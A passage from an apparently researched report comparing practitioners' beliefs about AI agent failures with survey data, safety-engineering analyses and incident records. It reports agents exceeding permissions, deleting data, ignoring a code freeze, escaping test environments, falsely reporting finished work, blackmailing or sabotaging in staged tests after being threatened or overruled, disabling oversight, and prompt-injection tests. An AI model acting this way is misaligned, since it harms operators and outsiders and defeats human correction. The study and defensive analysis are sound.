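The figures differ partly because the surveys count different things. An agent that looked something up online could count in SailPoint's survey, but few people would call that a security incident. Respondents also report more cases when a question has no time limit than when it covers only the past year. The difference between SailPoint's 80 per cent in 2025 and the Alliance's 53 per cent in 2026 is therefore not evidence of improvement.

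The Alliance's two results for the past year should be easier to compare, because the same organisation surveyed similar groups a few months apart. The results differ by 18 percentage points, and chance would seldom produce a gap of more than seven with random samples of those sizes. Growing use of agents may explain some of the gap, and differences in wording and recruitment probably matter too.

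The surveys differ even more on harm. In the Token Security survey, 65 per cent of organisations had apparently suffered material business impact from an incident, since nobody reported an incident without it. In EMA's survey, only 29 per cent had. The two figures can't both be good estimates for large companies in general.

Respondents also differ in how much they use agents and in how senior they are. SailPoint found that 82 per cent of companies used applications with AI agents. A later Ponemon Institute survey of 1,878 practitioners, funded by the software company OpenText, found that 38 per cent of organisations had fully or partly adopted agentic AI. Adoption is unlikely to have fallen that far, so the two surveys probably reached different people or defined agents differently. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65 per cent of Ponemon's top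 executives thought their organisation could respond to misuse such as prompt injection, compared with 35 per cent of staff and technicians. A survey of mostly executives could therefore produce very different results from a survey of the people who handle alerts.

Many respondents may not know what their agents have done. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that, in EMA's survey, 47 per cent had no reliable list of their agents. A company with poor monitoring could miss violations and report a clean record, or blame an agent for something an employee did.

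All these percentages count organisations, not agents or tasks. An organisation with many agents needs only one violation to answer "yes". If a company runs *m* agents for *t* years, and each oversteps *r* times a year on average, the chance of at least one violation is

*1 − e^(−m × t × r)*

If violations occur independently and at a steady rate, a company with 20 agents, each overstepping once in 19 years on average, has a 65 per cent chance of at least one violation in a single year. Nearly 40 per cent of the organisations in EMA's survey ran more than 20 agents. The survey's 65 per cent is therefore compatible with agents that overstep very rarely or do so every week.

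### What sponsors add

A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing any data, because it chooses the subject, often helps to write the questions, and decides which results to advertise. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing agents, paid for a survey that found unknown agents in 82 per cent of organisations. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time-to-Trust Phase as They Build AI Autonomy Foundations*, which reports that 84 per cent of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. Darktrace launched a product for monitoring agents on the day it announced its survey results. Zenity (2026) recommends its report to security leaders as data they can use to argue internally for spending on agent security.

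These companies all benefit from concern about agents, so agreement among their surveys is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent researchers would be. Analysts at the Alliance, a non-profit, interpreted the data for the Zenity and Token Security surveys, which offers some protection against biased analysis but less against biased questions.

Sponsors also mention attackers when reporting answers that did not. SailPoint's survey let respondents say that agents had revealed access credentials, but SailPoint (2025) announced that agents had been "tricked into revealing" them. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists security leaders' biggest worries as exposure of sensitive data (61 per cent), breaches of data security rules and policies (56 per cent) and misuse of AI tools (51 per cent). It describes them all as ways of manipulating a system, although an agent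 can also expose data by attaching the wrong file to an email.

SailPoint's respondents were less focused on attackers than the announcement suggests. When asked what makes agents a security risk, 60 per cent chose access to privileged data, 58 per cent chose unintended actions such as application failures, and 55 per cent chose decisions based on inaccurate data. Only 29 per cent chose hacking by an outsider, the lowest figure for any named risk. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that security staff see only attackers. It does not contradict the interviews, since people can recognise a risk on a list without thinking of it themselves. Some who chose access to privileged data may also have been thinking of an attacker exploiting it.

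### Concern and confidence

*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which reports Darktrace's survey of 1,540 people in October and November 2025, is the source of the widely quoted finding that 92 per cent of security professionals are concerned about AI agents. The company's press release on the same survey gives 76 per cent. Neither explains the difference, which could come from separate questions or from counting people who were only slightly concerned. Among security executives, 47 per cent were very or extremely concerned. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026 Survey Methodology* (2026) shows that only 8 per cent of respondents were operators, analysts or incident responders, so the survey mostly measures what managers think.

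SailPoint reported an even higher figure, saying that 96 per cent of respondents saw agents as a growing security risk. It got this figure by adding the 66 per cent who answered "yes" to the 30 per cent who answered "No, but they will be in the future".

The wording of a survey question can also make security staff look relaxed. Ivanti's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of security professionals felt some level of comfort with letting agents act without human review. Someone can be slightly concerned and slightly comfortable at once, so the Ivanti and Darktrace results may both be accurate. The permissions people give AI are more informative than their stated feelings. In Darktrace's survey, 14 per cent let AI act independently in their security operations centre, while 70 per cent required human approval.

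EMA's survey is the clearest sign that some security leaders are wrong about their own agents. In the survey, 94 per cent were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 per cent limited agents' access to what the task required (least privilege). Another 38.1 per cent gave broad access and reviewed it periodically. Nearly 11 per cent gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, as happened with Amazon's Kiro.

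If 94 per cent were confident and 67.3 per cent did not use least privilege, at least 61 per cent were confident without it. That figure includes people who were only "somewhat confident". If only the 48.5 per cent who were "very confident" are counted, the minimum falls to about 16 per cent of all respondents. Some of them could also have believed that their agents needed broad access. Even so, this is a substantial minority to be very confident without using least privilege. Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, suggests that such confidence usually comes from having a policy and assuming that people follow it.

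The Token Security survey contains a similar mismatch. 68 per cent of respondents said they were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, but 82 per cent had discovered unknown ones in the past year. At least half were therefore in both groups. Some may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents, so this mismatch is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the one about access.

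Comparisons of this kind are the most useful part of the sponsored surveys. The same people gave both answers, so a sample of unusually worried companies would not by itself create the gap. The incident figures support a weaker conclusion, that agents exceeding their permissions is a familiar problem in organisations that use them. They don't show how often an agent fails or whether agents are getting safer.

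### Where security staff learn about agents

None of these surveys appears to include a question about where respondents' beliefs came from, but there are some clues in the interviews. Participants cited demonstrations of prompt injection and data poisoning, which may be why attacks came to mind so readily. One red teamer had found a misconfigured Microsoft Copilot that gave access to every employee's salary. A head of security at an international company, reasoning from an old breach, expected companies to leave their OpenAI accounts exposed as they had once left cloud storage exposed.

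Vendors' claims also reach security staff through channels that look independent. The Cloud Security Alliance republished Darktrace's account of its own survey. Much of the expert comment in SecureWorld's article on EMA's findings came from two Cequence employees. In November 2026 Darktrace repeated a Microsoft slogan, "Agents are the new insiders", while promoting its own monitoring software. These examples show which claims are circulating, but not how much security staff believe them.

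Security professionals also form beliefs through daily use of AI, which mostly leads them to trust it. The manager who described reviews lapsing thought the habit begins outside security work. People use a language model for ordinary tasks, find that it works, and then rely on it in the operations centre, where an attacker may be trying to make it fail.

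## What engineers and software developers believe

Engineers learn to ask how a machine can fail without being attacked, through wear, bad design or careless operation. They probably think of an AI agent's own mistakes sooner than security staff do, because security staff usually start from an attacker. Many software developers also use agents every day, so they see mistakes firsthand.

### Developers of agent products at IBM

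The 35 IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed came from different product teams, and all had tried to reduce the risks of an agent they were building. Beforehand, each developer chose the three principles that concerned them most for their product from a list of eight, such as privacy or accountability. The interviewer then asked what the team had recently discussed under each one. The developers raised these concerns:

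| Concern | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results, with errors that grow over many steps | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on connected tools and data, or damage to them | 10 |
| Violations of the rules set for the agent | 8 |
| Poor reproducibility: different behaviour on similar tasks | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for what the agent does | 8 |
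| Errors that build up across several models and tools | 7 |
| Delays that build up in the same way | 4 |
| Attackers gaining access to the agent | 3 |

More than half of the engineers and developers worried that the agent would get things wrong, and attackers made up a smaller share of their concerns than of security staff's. The figure for connected tools and data covers accidents caused by the agent as well as attacks. One developer, who did not mention an attacker, said the cybersecurity team had flagged an IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine.

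The eight developers who worried about rule violations had usually written the rules into the agent's instructions. One of them concluded that such constraints "are not really constraints". This matters to an engineer because a written rule only tells the agent what not to do, while a file permission blocks its access. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, compares the limit each user stated with the limit the software enforced.

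Without guidance, these developers relied on their own judgement, earlier AI work and nearby colleagues. Nine described agents as too new for their organisation to have established practices or experts. One had "zero resources available", and another could find no senior colleagues to ask because so few people had built an agent. Eight said they had to separate hype from what agents could do. Experience with chatbots probably prepares developers better for wrong answers than for deleted folders, because a chatbot without tools cannot delete anything.

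Fifteen of the 35 participants were AI engineers or research scientists, and IBM had an AI ethics board and AI governance software. If people this close to AI had to learn on their own, a mechanical engineer whose employer has just bought an agent may have even less guidance. But all 35 worked at IBM, and Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had experience with these risks, so the counts don't show how common each worry is among developers in general.

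### Priorities and controls

Each developer also ranked five risks, which Lee and colleagues drew at random from those the developer had called relevant. The five differed from person to person, so the rankings cannot be combined into one list. When ranking the risks, 14 developers considered the effect on the quality of the agent's work, 13 considered whether users would adopt the product, 12 considered how severe a failure in live use would be, and 11 considered legal compliance. Some ranked a risk higher because they did not know how to fix it.

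A high rank therefore does not mean that a developer expects the failure to happen often, although beliefs about frequency did influence some rankings. One developer was less concerned about faulty tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may match the developer's experience, but even a very low error rate matters if one of the tools can delete a database.

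In the last exercise, developers drew a bow-tie diagram, a method from safety engineering. They put the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then added preventive controls for the causes and protective controls for the consequences. For example, if the risk is that an agent deletes files, a vague instruction could be a cause, and a confirmation step could be the preventive control. Lost work would be a consequence, and a backup would be the protective control.

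Fifteen developers made their agent more predictable by fixing some of its steps or answers in advance. Fourteen checked its work, often with a second AI model. Nine controlled which data and tools it could use, and seven had a person approve or revise its actions. Many of these controls reduced the independence that made the agent useful, and twelve developers described a trade-off between safety and performance.

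Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, since many relied on a language model. One said that a model-based check adds "another point of failure". Engineers often calculate the benefit of a second check by multiplying the two failure rates. If an agent makes a serious error in 5 per cent of tasks and the checker misses 10 per cent of errors, only 0.5 per cent of tasks should end in an undetected error. This assumes that the checker misses the agent's errors no more often than it misses anyone else's. If the same ambiguous phrase misleads both models, the true figure could be close to 5 per cent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists a related problem, "monoculture collapse", among the ways groups of agents fail.

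### Two analyses of a deleted folder

Safety engineers have several methods for finding failures before they happen. In one of them, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a machine part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would follow. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) calls it a bottom-up approach for this reason. FMEA is much older than AI agents, and *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a US defence procedure for it from 1980.

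Suppose the patching agent needs disk space and can delete files to get it. A component analysis might include these entries:

| Part | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disk monitor | Reports a full disk when there is room | The agent deletes files unnecessarily |
| Language model | Writes the wrong file path | The agent deletes the wrong folder |
| Deletion tool | Reports success after failing | The installation stops for lack of space |
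| Backup system | Saves a corrupt copy | Nobody can restore a deleted folder |

In a common version of the method, the team scores each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. If the wrong file path gets 9, 2 and 3 and the deletion tool's false success gets 4, 5 and 6, the results are 54 and 120, so the team deals with the false success first. The frequency score is the hardest to justify for a language model. A pump manufacturer can run a thousand pumps until they fail, but a model's error rate changes with the task and the wording of the request.

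Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for identifying accidents that can happen even when every part of a system works. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), analysts first identify losses, then hazards, then unsafe control actions, and finally the safety constraints that would prevent them. A control action is anything one part of a system does to direct another, such as an agent's command to delete a folder.

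Suppose the disk really is full and the agent chooses a folder labelled "temp", which it has permission to delete. The deletion tool works, and the backup system makes its copy at midnight, as scheduled. But an employee saved the day's only test results in that folder at noon. The agent deletes the folder at three, and the results are lost even though no part has broken.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a checklist of six ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the command to delete a folder, the answers might be:

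- Absent: the disk stays full and the laptop goes without its patch.
- Incorrect: the agent deletes a folder that someone needs.
- Mistimed: it deletes the folder before the midnight backup.
- In the wrong sequence: it deletes first and asks the owner afterwards.
- Prolonged: it goes on deleting after it has enough space.
- Stopped early: it removes half of a program and leaves the rest unusable.

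The mistimed deletion leads to a clear constraint, that the agent may delete only files for which the backup system has confirmed a copy. A component analysis could easily miss this, because there is no faulty part to list. Component analysis is better at exposing the corrupt backup, since it requires examining the backup system by itself. The two methods also overlap, since a careful team could list "chooses a folder without a backup" as a fault of the model, although nobody may have specified what a correct choice would be.

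System analysis also covers the information people use to control a machine. If an agent reports that it patched 400 laptops when the installer confirmed only 310, the administrator sees no reason to step in. An analyst who treats that report as feedback will ask what happens when it is wrong, and may add an independent count of patched laptops.

The work grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system's 20 control actions could be unsafe in a total of 80 ways, with 320 scenarios leading to a loss. An agent that can type any command has no fixed list of actions, so the analyst has to group the possible actions or the company has to restrict the agent's tools. Neither method alone shows how often the agent will delete the wrong folder. The methods show which failures an engineer could find, but an engineer who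 has never applied them to an agent may have quite different failures in mind.

### Trust in the 2026 developer surveys

The largest recent survey of developers' trust in AI is the *Developer Survey 2026* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The question about trust in the output of AI tools or agents drew 14,304 responses. Forty-eight per cent of respondents trusted the output when they could easily verify it, 16 per cent trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and another 16 per cent trusted it for many tasks but not important decisions. Seven per cent trusted it for important decisions too, and 12 per cent did not trust it for most work.

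Stack Overflow adds the first four groups together and reports that 87 per cent had some trust in AI, up from 31 per cent the year before. Most of that rise could come from the change in answer options. The 2025 survey used a scale from high trust to high distrust, with no conditional answers. A developer who checks every line might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. Our World in Data also cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

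Concern about agents seems to have eased a little. The Decoder reported that 87 per cent of developers in the 2025 survey worried about the accuracy of agents and 81 per cent about security and privacy. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which covers a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April, compares only the shares who strongly agreed that accuracy and security were barriers to using agents. Those shares fell from 57 to 47 per cent for accuracy and from 56 to 44 per cent for security. The share using agents at work rose from 31 to 59 per cent over the same period. Better agents, more experience and a different group of respondents could each explain part of the change.

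A smaller survey is more useful for beliefs about particular failures. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026. It kept 203 responses and discarded 380, most of them because the person had finished too quickly. When asked which problems they often met, 41 per cent of respondents chose agents claiming to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The same share chose overcomplicated solutions, and 39 per cent chose output that looked plausible but was incorrect.

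Sixty-five per cent of the developers said they had interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task, 54 per cent because it had taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they had asked. About a third had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Developers who base their trust on verification may overestimate how much they can verify. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 per cent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, reports that 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common worry in the group.

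Reviewing code also misses some of what an agent does, because an agent may read a password file or delete data while it works and leave no sign in the finished program. Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a fifth of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. Many developers seem to look for failure in the finished program, as they would with a human programmer's work, and pay less attention to what the agent did while writing it.

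Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because developers who approve too much may have more incidents to report.

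### Engineers outside software

Most of the people in these surveys work in software, so the results are weak evidence about engineers who run power stations or design railway signals. *Agents on a leash* reports daily use at 38 per cent in manufacturing, 17 per cent in energy and 44 per cent in software development. But a respondent in manufacturing may be a programmer who works for a factory, and usage figures do not measure what people expect to go wrong.

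Wu and colleagues' survey comes closer, because it included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these developers reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. This is a reason not to assume that people in safety-critical work are more careful with agents. But they are still software developers using coding agents, and none of these surveys reports separately what plant, infrastructure or systems engineers believe about agent failures.

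Habits from other branches of engineering could help or mislead. Plant engineers are used to hazard analysis and irreversible actions, while many programmers are not. But they may also expect a machine that has passed a test to keep behaving the same way, whereas an agent can choose different tools and steps for a similar task, as eight of the IBM developers had noticed.

### Many small failures, few large ones

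Someone who uses an agent every day sees hundreds of ordinary runs that no film, conference talk or news story would include. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give an idea of what those runs contain. They studied 20,574 real coding sessions, used an AI model to find places where the developer had objected to something the agent did, and sorted the resulting 16,118 episodes by cost. The last column of this table converts their totals to a developer who runs five sessions a day for 220 working days:

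| Cost of the episode | In 20,574 sessions | Expected in 1,100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Only effort or trust | about 14,590 | 780 |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 1,361 | 73 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 0.59 |

If severe episodes occur independently and at a steady rate, about 55 per cent of such developers (*e^(−0.59)*) would finish the year with several hundred annoyances and no severe episode. A company with 200 of them would expect nearly 120 severe episodes that year. In one of the 11 severe cases, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

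The figure of 11 is rough because the AI model's severity labels matched the human experts' in only 64 per cent of a test sample, and the sessions came from developers who had made their logs public. The large difference between small and severe failures is more reliable than the exact rate.

Psychologists have found that people who learn about risks from experience often give rare outcomes too little weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) had some students read the odds of simple gambles, while others learned them by pressing buttons and seeing what came up. Those who pressed buttons chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, partly because many stopped before they had seen a rare outcome as often as its odds implied, or at all. A famous incident such as the Replit deletion can have the opposite effect, by making a rare failure easy to remember. A developer may be subject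 to both effects, and it is hard to predict which will influence their expectations more.

Engineers hear about severe failures largely from one another. In the post *Poll*, Sutter (2026), a programmer who specialises in C++, describes regular reports from many companies of agents deleting live data, escaping their test environments or acting when told to do nothing. He asked readers whether they had seen an agent do harm or had heard about it directly from someone who had. The question excludes stories passed through several people, but it can count the same incident many times, since all 30 members of a team that watched an agent wipe a database can answer yes.

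Daily use also teaches people most about failures that appear quickly. A program that won't start produces an error within seconds, while a security hole may go unnoticed for years. The work people give to agents narrows their experience further. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and only 20 per cent used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Developers are most likely to catch mistakes in familiar code, and mistakes there are easiest to undo, so an agent's good record on such code is weak evidence about what it would do with access to a live system.

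Even experienced developers may have seen different failures, depending on how they use agents. Tang and colleagues found that faulty code made up 23 per cent of episodes when people used an agent inside a code editor, but 8 per cent when they directed it from a command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. Violations of an explicit instruction made up 32 per cent of episodes in editors and 49 per cent on the command line. Damage on the command line also more often extended beyond the code, for example to a live website.

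Experience can also go out of date. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent overall. The share involving faulty code shrank, while the share in which agents broke instructions or made false reports grew, though the number of such episodes may not have. A developer who learned in early 2025 that agents write buggy code may still be testing the code carefully but trusting the agent's account of its own work.

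## How the beliefs compare with the record

Psychologists test people's beliefs about how common something is by comparing their estimates with a reliable count. The best-known studies concern causes of death, which are counted in official statistics. Nobody keeps such statistics on the failures of AI agents, so comparing practitioners' beliefs with the record can establish less about how accurate those beliefs are.

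### Judged and counted deaths

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of a civic group, the League of Women Voters, compared 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they chose the cause they thought killed more people in the United States and estimated how many times more. They usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose strokes.

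In another experiment, 74 people recruited through a student newspaper estimated how many Americans died each year from each cause. As a guide, Lichtenstein and colleagues told about half of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The table gives some of that group's average estimates as geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
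|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also tended to give higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones of similar frequency. Falls and homicide killed about the same number of people, but the estimate for homicide was more than three times the estimate for falls.

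News coverage was an obvious possible explanation. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of a local newspaper from 1975 and found reports of 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) compared the coverage in two newspapers with the same judgements and concluded that the coverage and the judgements were biased in similar ways. *Charting Death*, an online essay, quotes their finding that the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together. Disease killed about 92 times as many people as homicide, according to the death rates in the 1978 study.

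News coverage is still far from proportional to deaths. Our World in Data compared the causes of American deaths in 2023 with their coverage in three news outlets. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times its share, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics.

The claim that people's estimates follow the news has weaker support. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media gave dramatic causes too much attention. But people overestimated dramatic causes relative to less dramatic ones only in the original American data, and the three studies together gave moderate evidence against such a bias. The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances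 predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

Pachur suggests that people consider where an example came from and discount examples from the media. This seems to conflict with the research on fiction, in which readers often forgot where they had learned a fact. The two findings may be compatible, because remembering a wrong fact from a story is a different task from judging how common diabetes is.

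If Pachur is right, news coverage alone may not lead practitioners to overestimate agent failures, and their colleagues' experiences may matter more. Those experiences can also be unrepresentative. An analyst in a security operations centre works with people who spend their days on attacks, so most of the agent failures they discuss may be attacks.

### Why agents allow only a weaker test

Death records could be compared with newspaper coverage because doctors certify a death from diabetes whether or not a journalist hears of it. The public record of agent failures is not independent of the news, so a practitioner's beliefs could match it closely just because both come from the same stories.

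Suppose agents fail 1,000 times in a year. Of these failures, 900 are false reports by the agent that no attacker caused, and 100 are hijackings by an attacker. If 1 per cent of the false reports and half of the hijackings become public, a collection of public incidents will contain 9 false reports and 50 hijackings. A security manager who believes that attackers cause 85 per cent of failures will be almost exactly right about the collection, although the true figure for all failures is 10 per cent.

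One recorded failure is still enough to refute a belief that failures of that kind never happen. The record can also show whether a way of thinking leaves out a whole group of known cases.

### What an attacker-only view leaves out

The Agent Incident Registry contains 179 field cases in which harm occurred. No attacker triggered the failure in 87 of them (49 per cent), so someone who planned only for attackers would have had no reason to expect those cases.

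The figure does not apply directly to AI agents in the usual sense, because at least 43 of the 87 cases involved physical autonomous machines that do not use generative AI. Kumar and colleagues list 78 field cases in which a generative system itself acted and harm occurred, and 34 of these (44 per cent) had no attacker. This narrower figure supports much the same conclusion.

Kumar and colleagues then examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for measuring how well agents resist prompt injection. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks. In every case, the tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction, and the agent passes if it ignores the instruction.

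All 1,054 cases therefore depend on an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a live database by mistake. InjecAgent's purpose is to test prompt injection, and a good result is not evidence that an agent is safe in general. The cases also resemble only three of the 12 kinds of system in the registry: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing for failures that don't involve an attacker by varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and its means of recovery. A tester of the patching agent could supply an out-of-date inventory, fill the disk, withdraw a permission halfway through or break the backup.

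The true share of agent failures in ordinary use that have no attacker may differ from 44 or 49 per cent, because attacks and accidents may not be equally likely to enter the registry. If attacks were twice as likely as accidents to enter it, the 78 cases would correspond to a true share of 61 per cent, and if they were half as likely, 28 per cent. The registry also counts a malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had, so a count of people harmed could look quite different.

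### Common beliefs, graded

The grades below cover whether and why something happens, because the record seldom shows how often. "Supported" means documented cases outside staged tests match the belief. "Partly supported" means the evidence fits only a narrower version of it. "Unsupported" means the evidence contradicts the belief or contains no clear case of it, and "untestable" means existing records could not confirm or refute it.

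| Belief | Grade | What the evidence does support |
|---|---|---|
| Agents turn on their operators out of hostility | Unsupported | Some models act against their operators in staged tests |
| Agents harm others in pursuit of a task | Supported | The belief as stated |
| Attackers hijack agents | Supported | The belief as stated |
| Attackers cause more failures than agents' own mistakes do | Untestable | Both kinds of failure have harmed people |
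| Errors compound | Partly supported | Early mistakes often spoil later steps, but not at a steady rate |
| Permissions hold | Partly supported | Limits enforced by software are stronger than written rules |
| People can always switch the system off | Unsupported | People can often stop an agent, sometimes too late |

**Hostility.** In staged tests, models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged a project after the project's leader overruled it. People who believe AI agents are hostile go further and attribute such acts to a wish to harm operators. But no model in the blackmail experiments blackmailed anyone when nothing threatened it, which is not what one would expect if the models simply wished their operators harm.

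The 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X include no clear case of an agent being hostile to its operator. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent attacked a matplotlib volunteer who was not its operator in a blog post. The evidence gives no good reason to believe that models are hostile, but it cannot rule hostility out, because a hostile model that hid its motives perfectly would leave the same record as a model with no hostility.

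Of the fears that once sounded like fiction, **harm in pursuit of a task** now has the clearest documented example. Colonel Hamilton's drone was a thought experiment, but in 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

The models treated a restriction as an obstacle to completing their task, which is the part of Hamilton's story that specialists had found plausible. The resemblance is otherwise limited, because nobody died, the harm fell on outsiders instead of the operator, and people had told the models to attack something.

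Agents have also harmed outsiders during ordinary work. One removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that the people who lost service when Amazon's Kiro deleted an environment had never interacted with the agent. Many practitioners think first about how an agent could harm their own organisation, and these cases are a reason to consider everyone else it could affect.

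Most published hijackings of AI agents, including EchoLeak, are demonstrations, so it is fair to ask whether attackers do this in practice. The registry contains 56 attacks or attempted attacks in which a generative system acted, and 44 of them caused actual harm. Some of the 44 may involve people who deliberately misused their own agents, so the figure is not a count of hijackings. In a separate case that began as a vulnerability disclosure, someone used an exposed credential for publishing software to release an unauthorised version of a package.

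Security staff are right to expect attackers to hijack agents, because language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's text. They have weaker grounds for ranking hijacking above agents' own mistakes, because the public learns about the two kinds of failure through different channels.

The bug-fixing experiment by Jin and colleagues and the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced are good evidence that errors compound as agents build on their own mistakes.

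The usual formula, *pⁿ*, where *p* is the success rate on a single segment and *n* is the number of segments, is a poor predictor of how much success falls as chains get longer. Matching the APIFlow-Bench result for twenty-part chains would require a success rate of 98.4 per cent on single segments, but the model failed more than three times as often as that rate implies. Lenient grading explains some of the difference. An engineer who used the formula to decide how long an agent may run unsupervised could still be far too cautious in one setting and not cautious enough in another.

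Written rules and software-enforced limits on what an agent may do have both failed. Replit's agent ignored a written instruction to freeze code changes. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a software flaw, and Kiro's inherited access let it bypass an approval rule.

An agent can also cause damage while staying within its limits. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but it could wipe its whole local email setup.

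The record probably makes permissions look less effective than they are, because it contains few cases in which a limit stopped an agent. The failures are good evidence that permissions do not always hold, but they do not show that permissions are useless.

**The off switch.** Many incidents contradict the belief that people can always switch an agent off. Among those that Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified, people saw the failure but had no chance to stop it in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy cases, compared with 1 per cent of the low-autonomy ones.

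Two cases show why autonomy matters. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist during a two-hour conversation that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. He could have closed the window at any time. The Meta director whose agent was deleting her email could also stop it, but only from a computer that she had to reach first.

Switching an agent off does not undo what it has already done. Ending Claude Mythos 5's run, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the outside systems that had installed it. A practitioner can therefore doubt that shutdown will always be enough without believing that an agent will resist it, though models in staged tests have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism.

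### Specialists on the off switch

Machine learning specialists also disagree about whether AIs that behave badly can always be turned off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. Thirty-five per cent agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

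People who knew more about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to agree. Of those who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Everyone in the survey had a background in machine learning, so technical training alone does not seem to lead people to question the off switch.

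The gap is weak evidence that learning about oversight changes people's minds. Only about 26 respondents (23 per cent) knew the concept well, so the 15 per cent is about four people. People who already doubt that an off switch would work may also be more likely to study oversight. Field had respondents read short texts about AI, three of them about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and many of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

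The statement is also ambiguous. A respondent could agree because every current system runs on a computer with a power supply, or disagree because a future system might copy itself elsewhere. Neither answer would show whether the respondent expects an agent to delete 200 emails before anyone can switch it off.

### Which specialists to compare with

Comparisons between specialists and the public depend heavily on whom researchers count as a specialist. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years.

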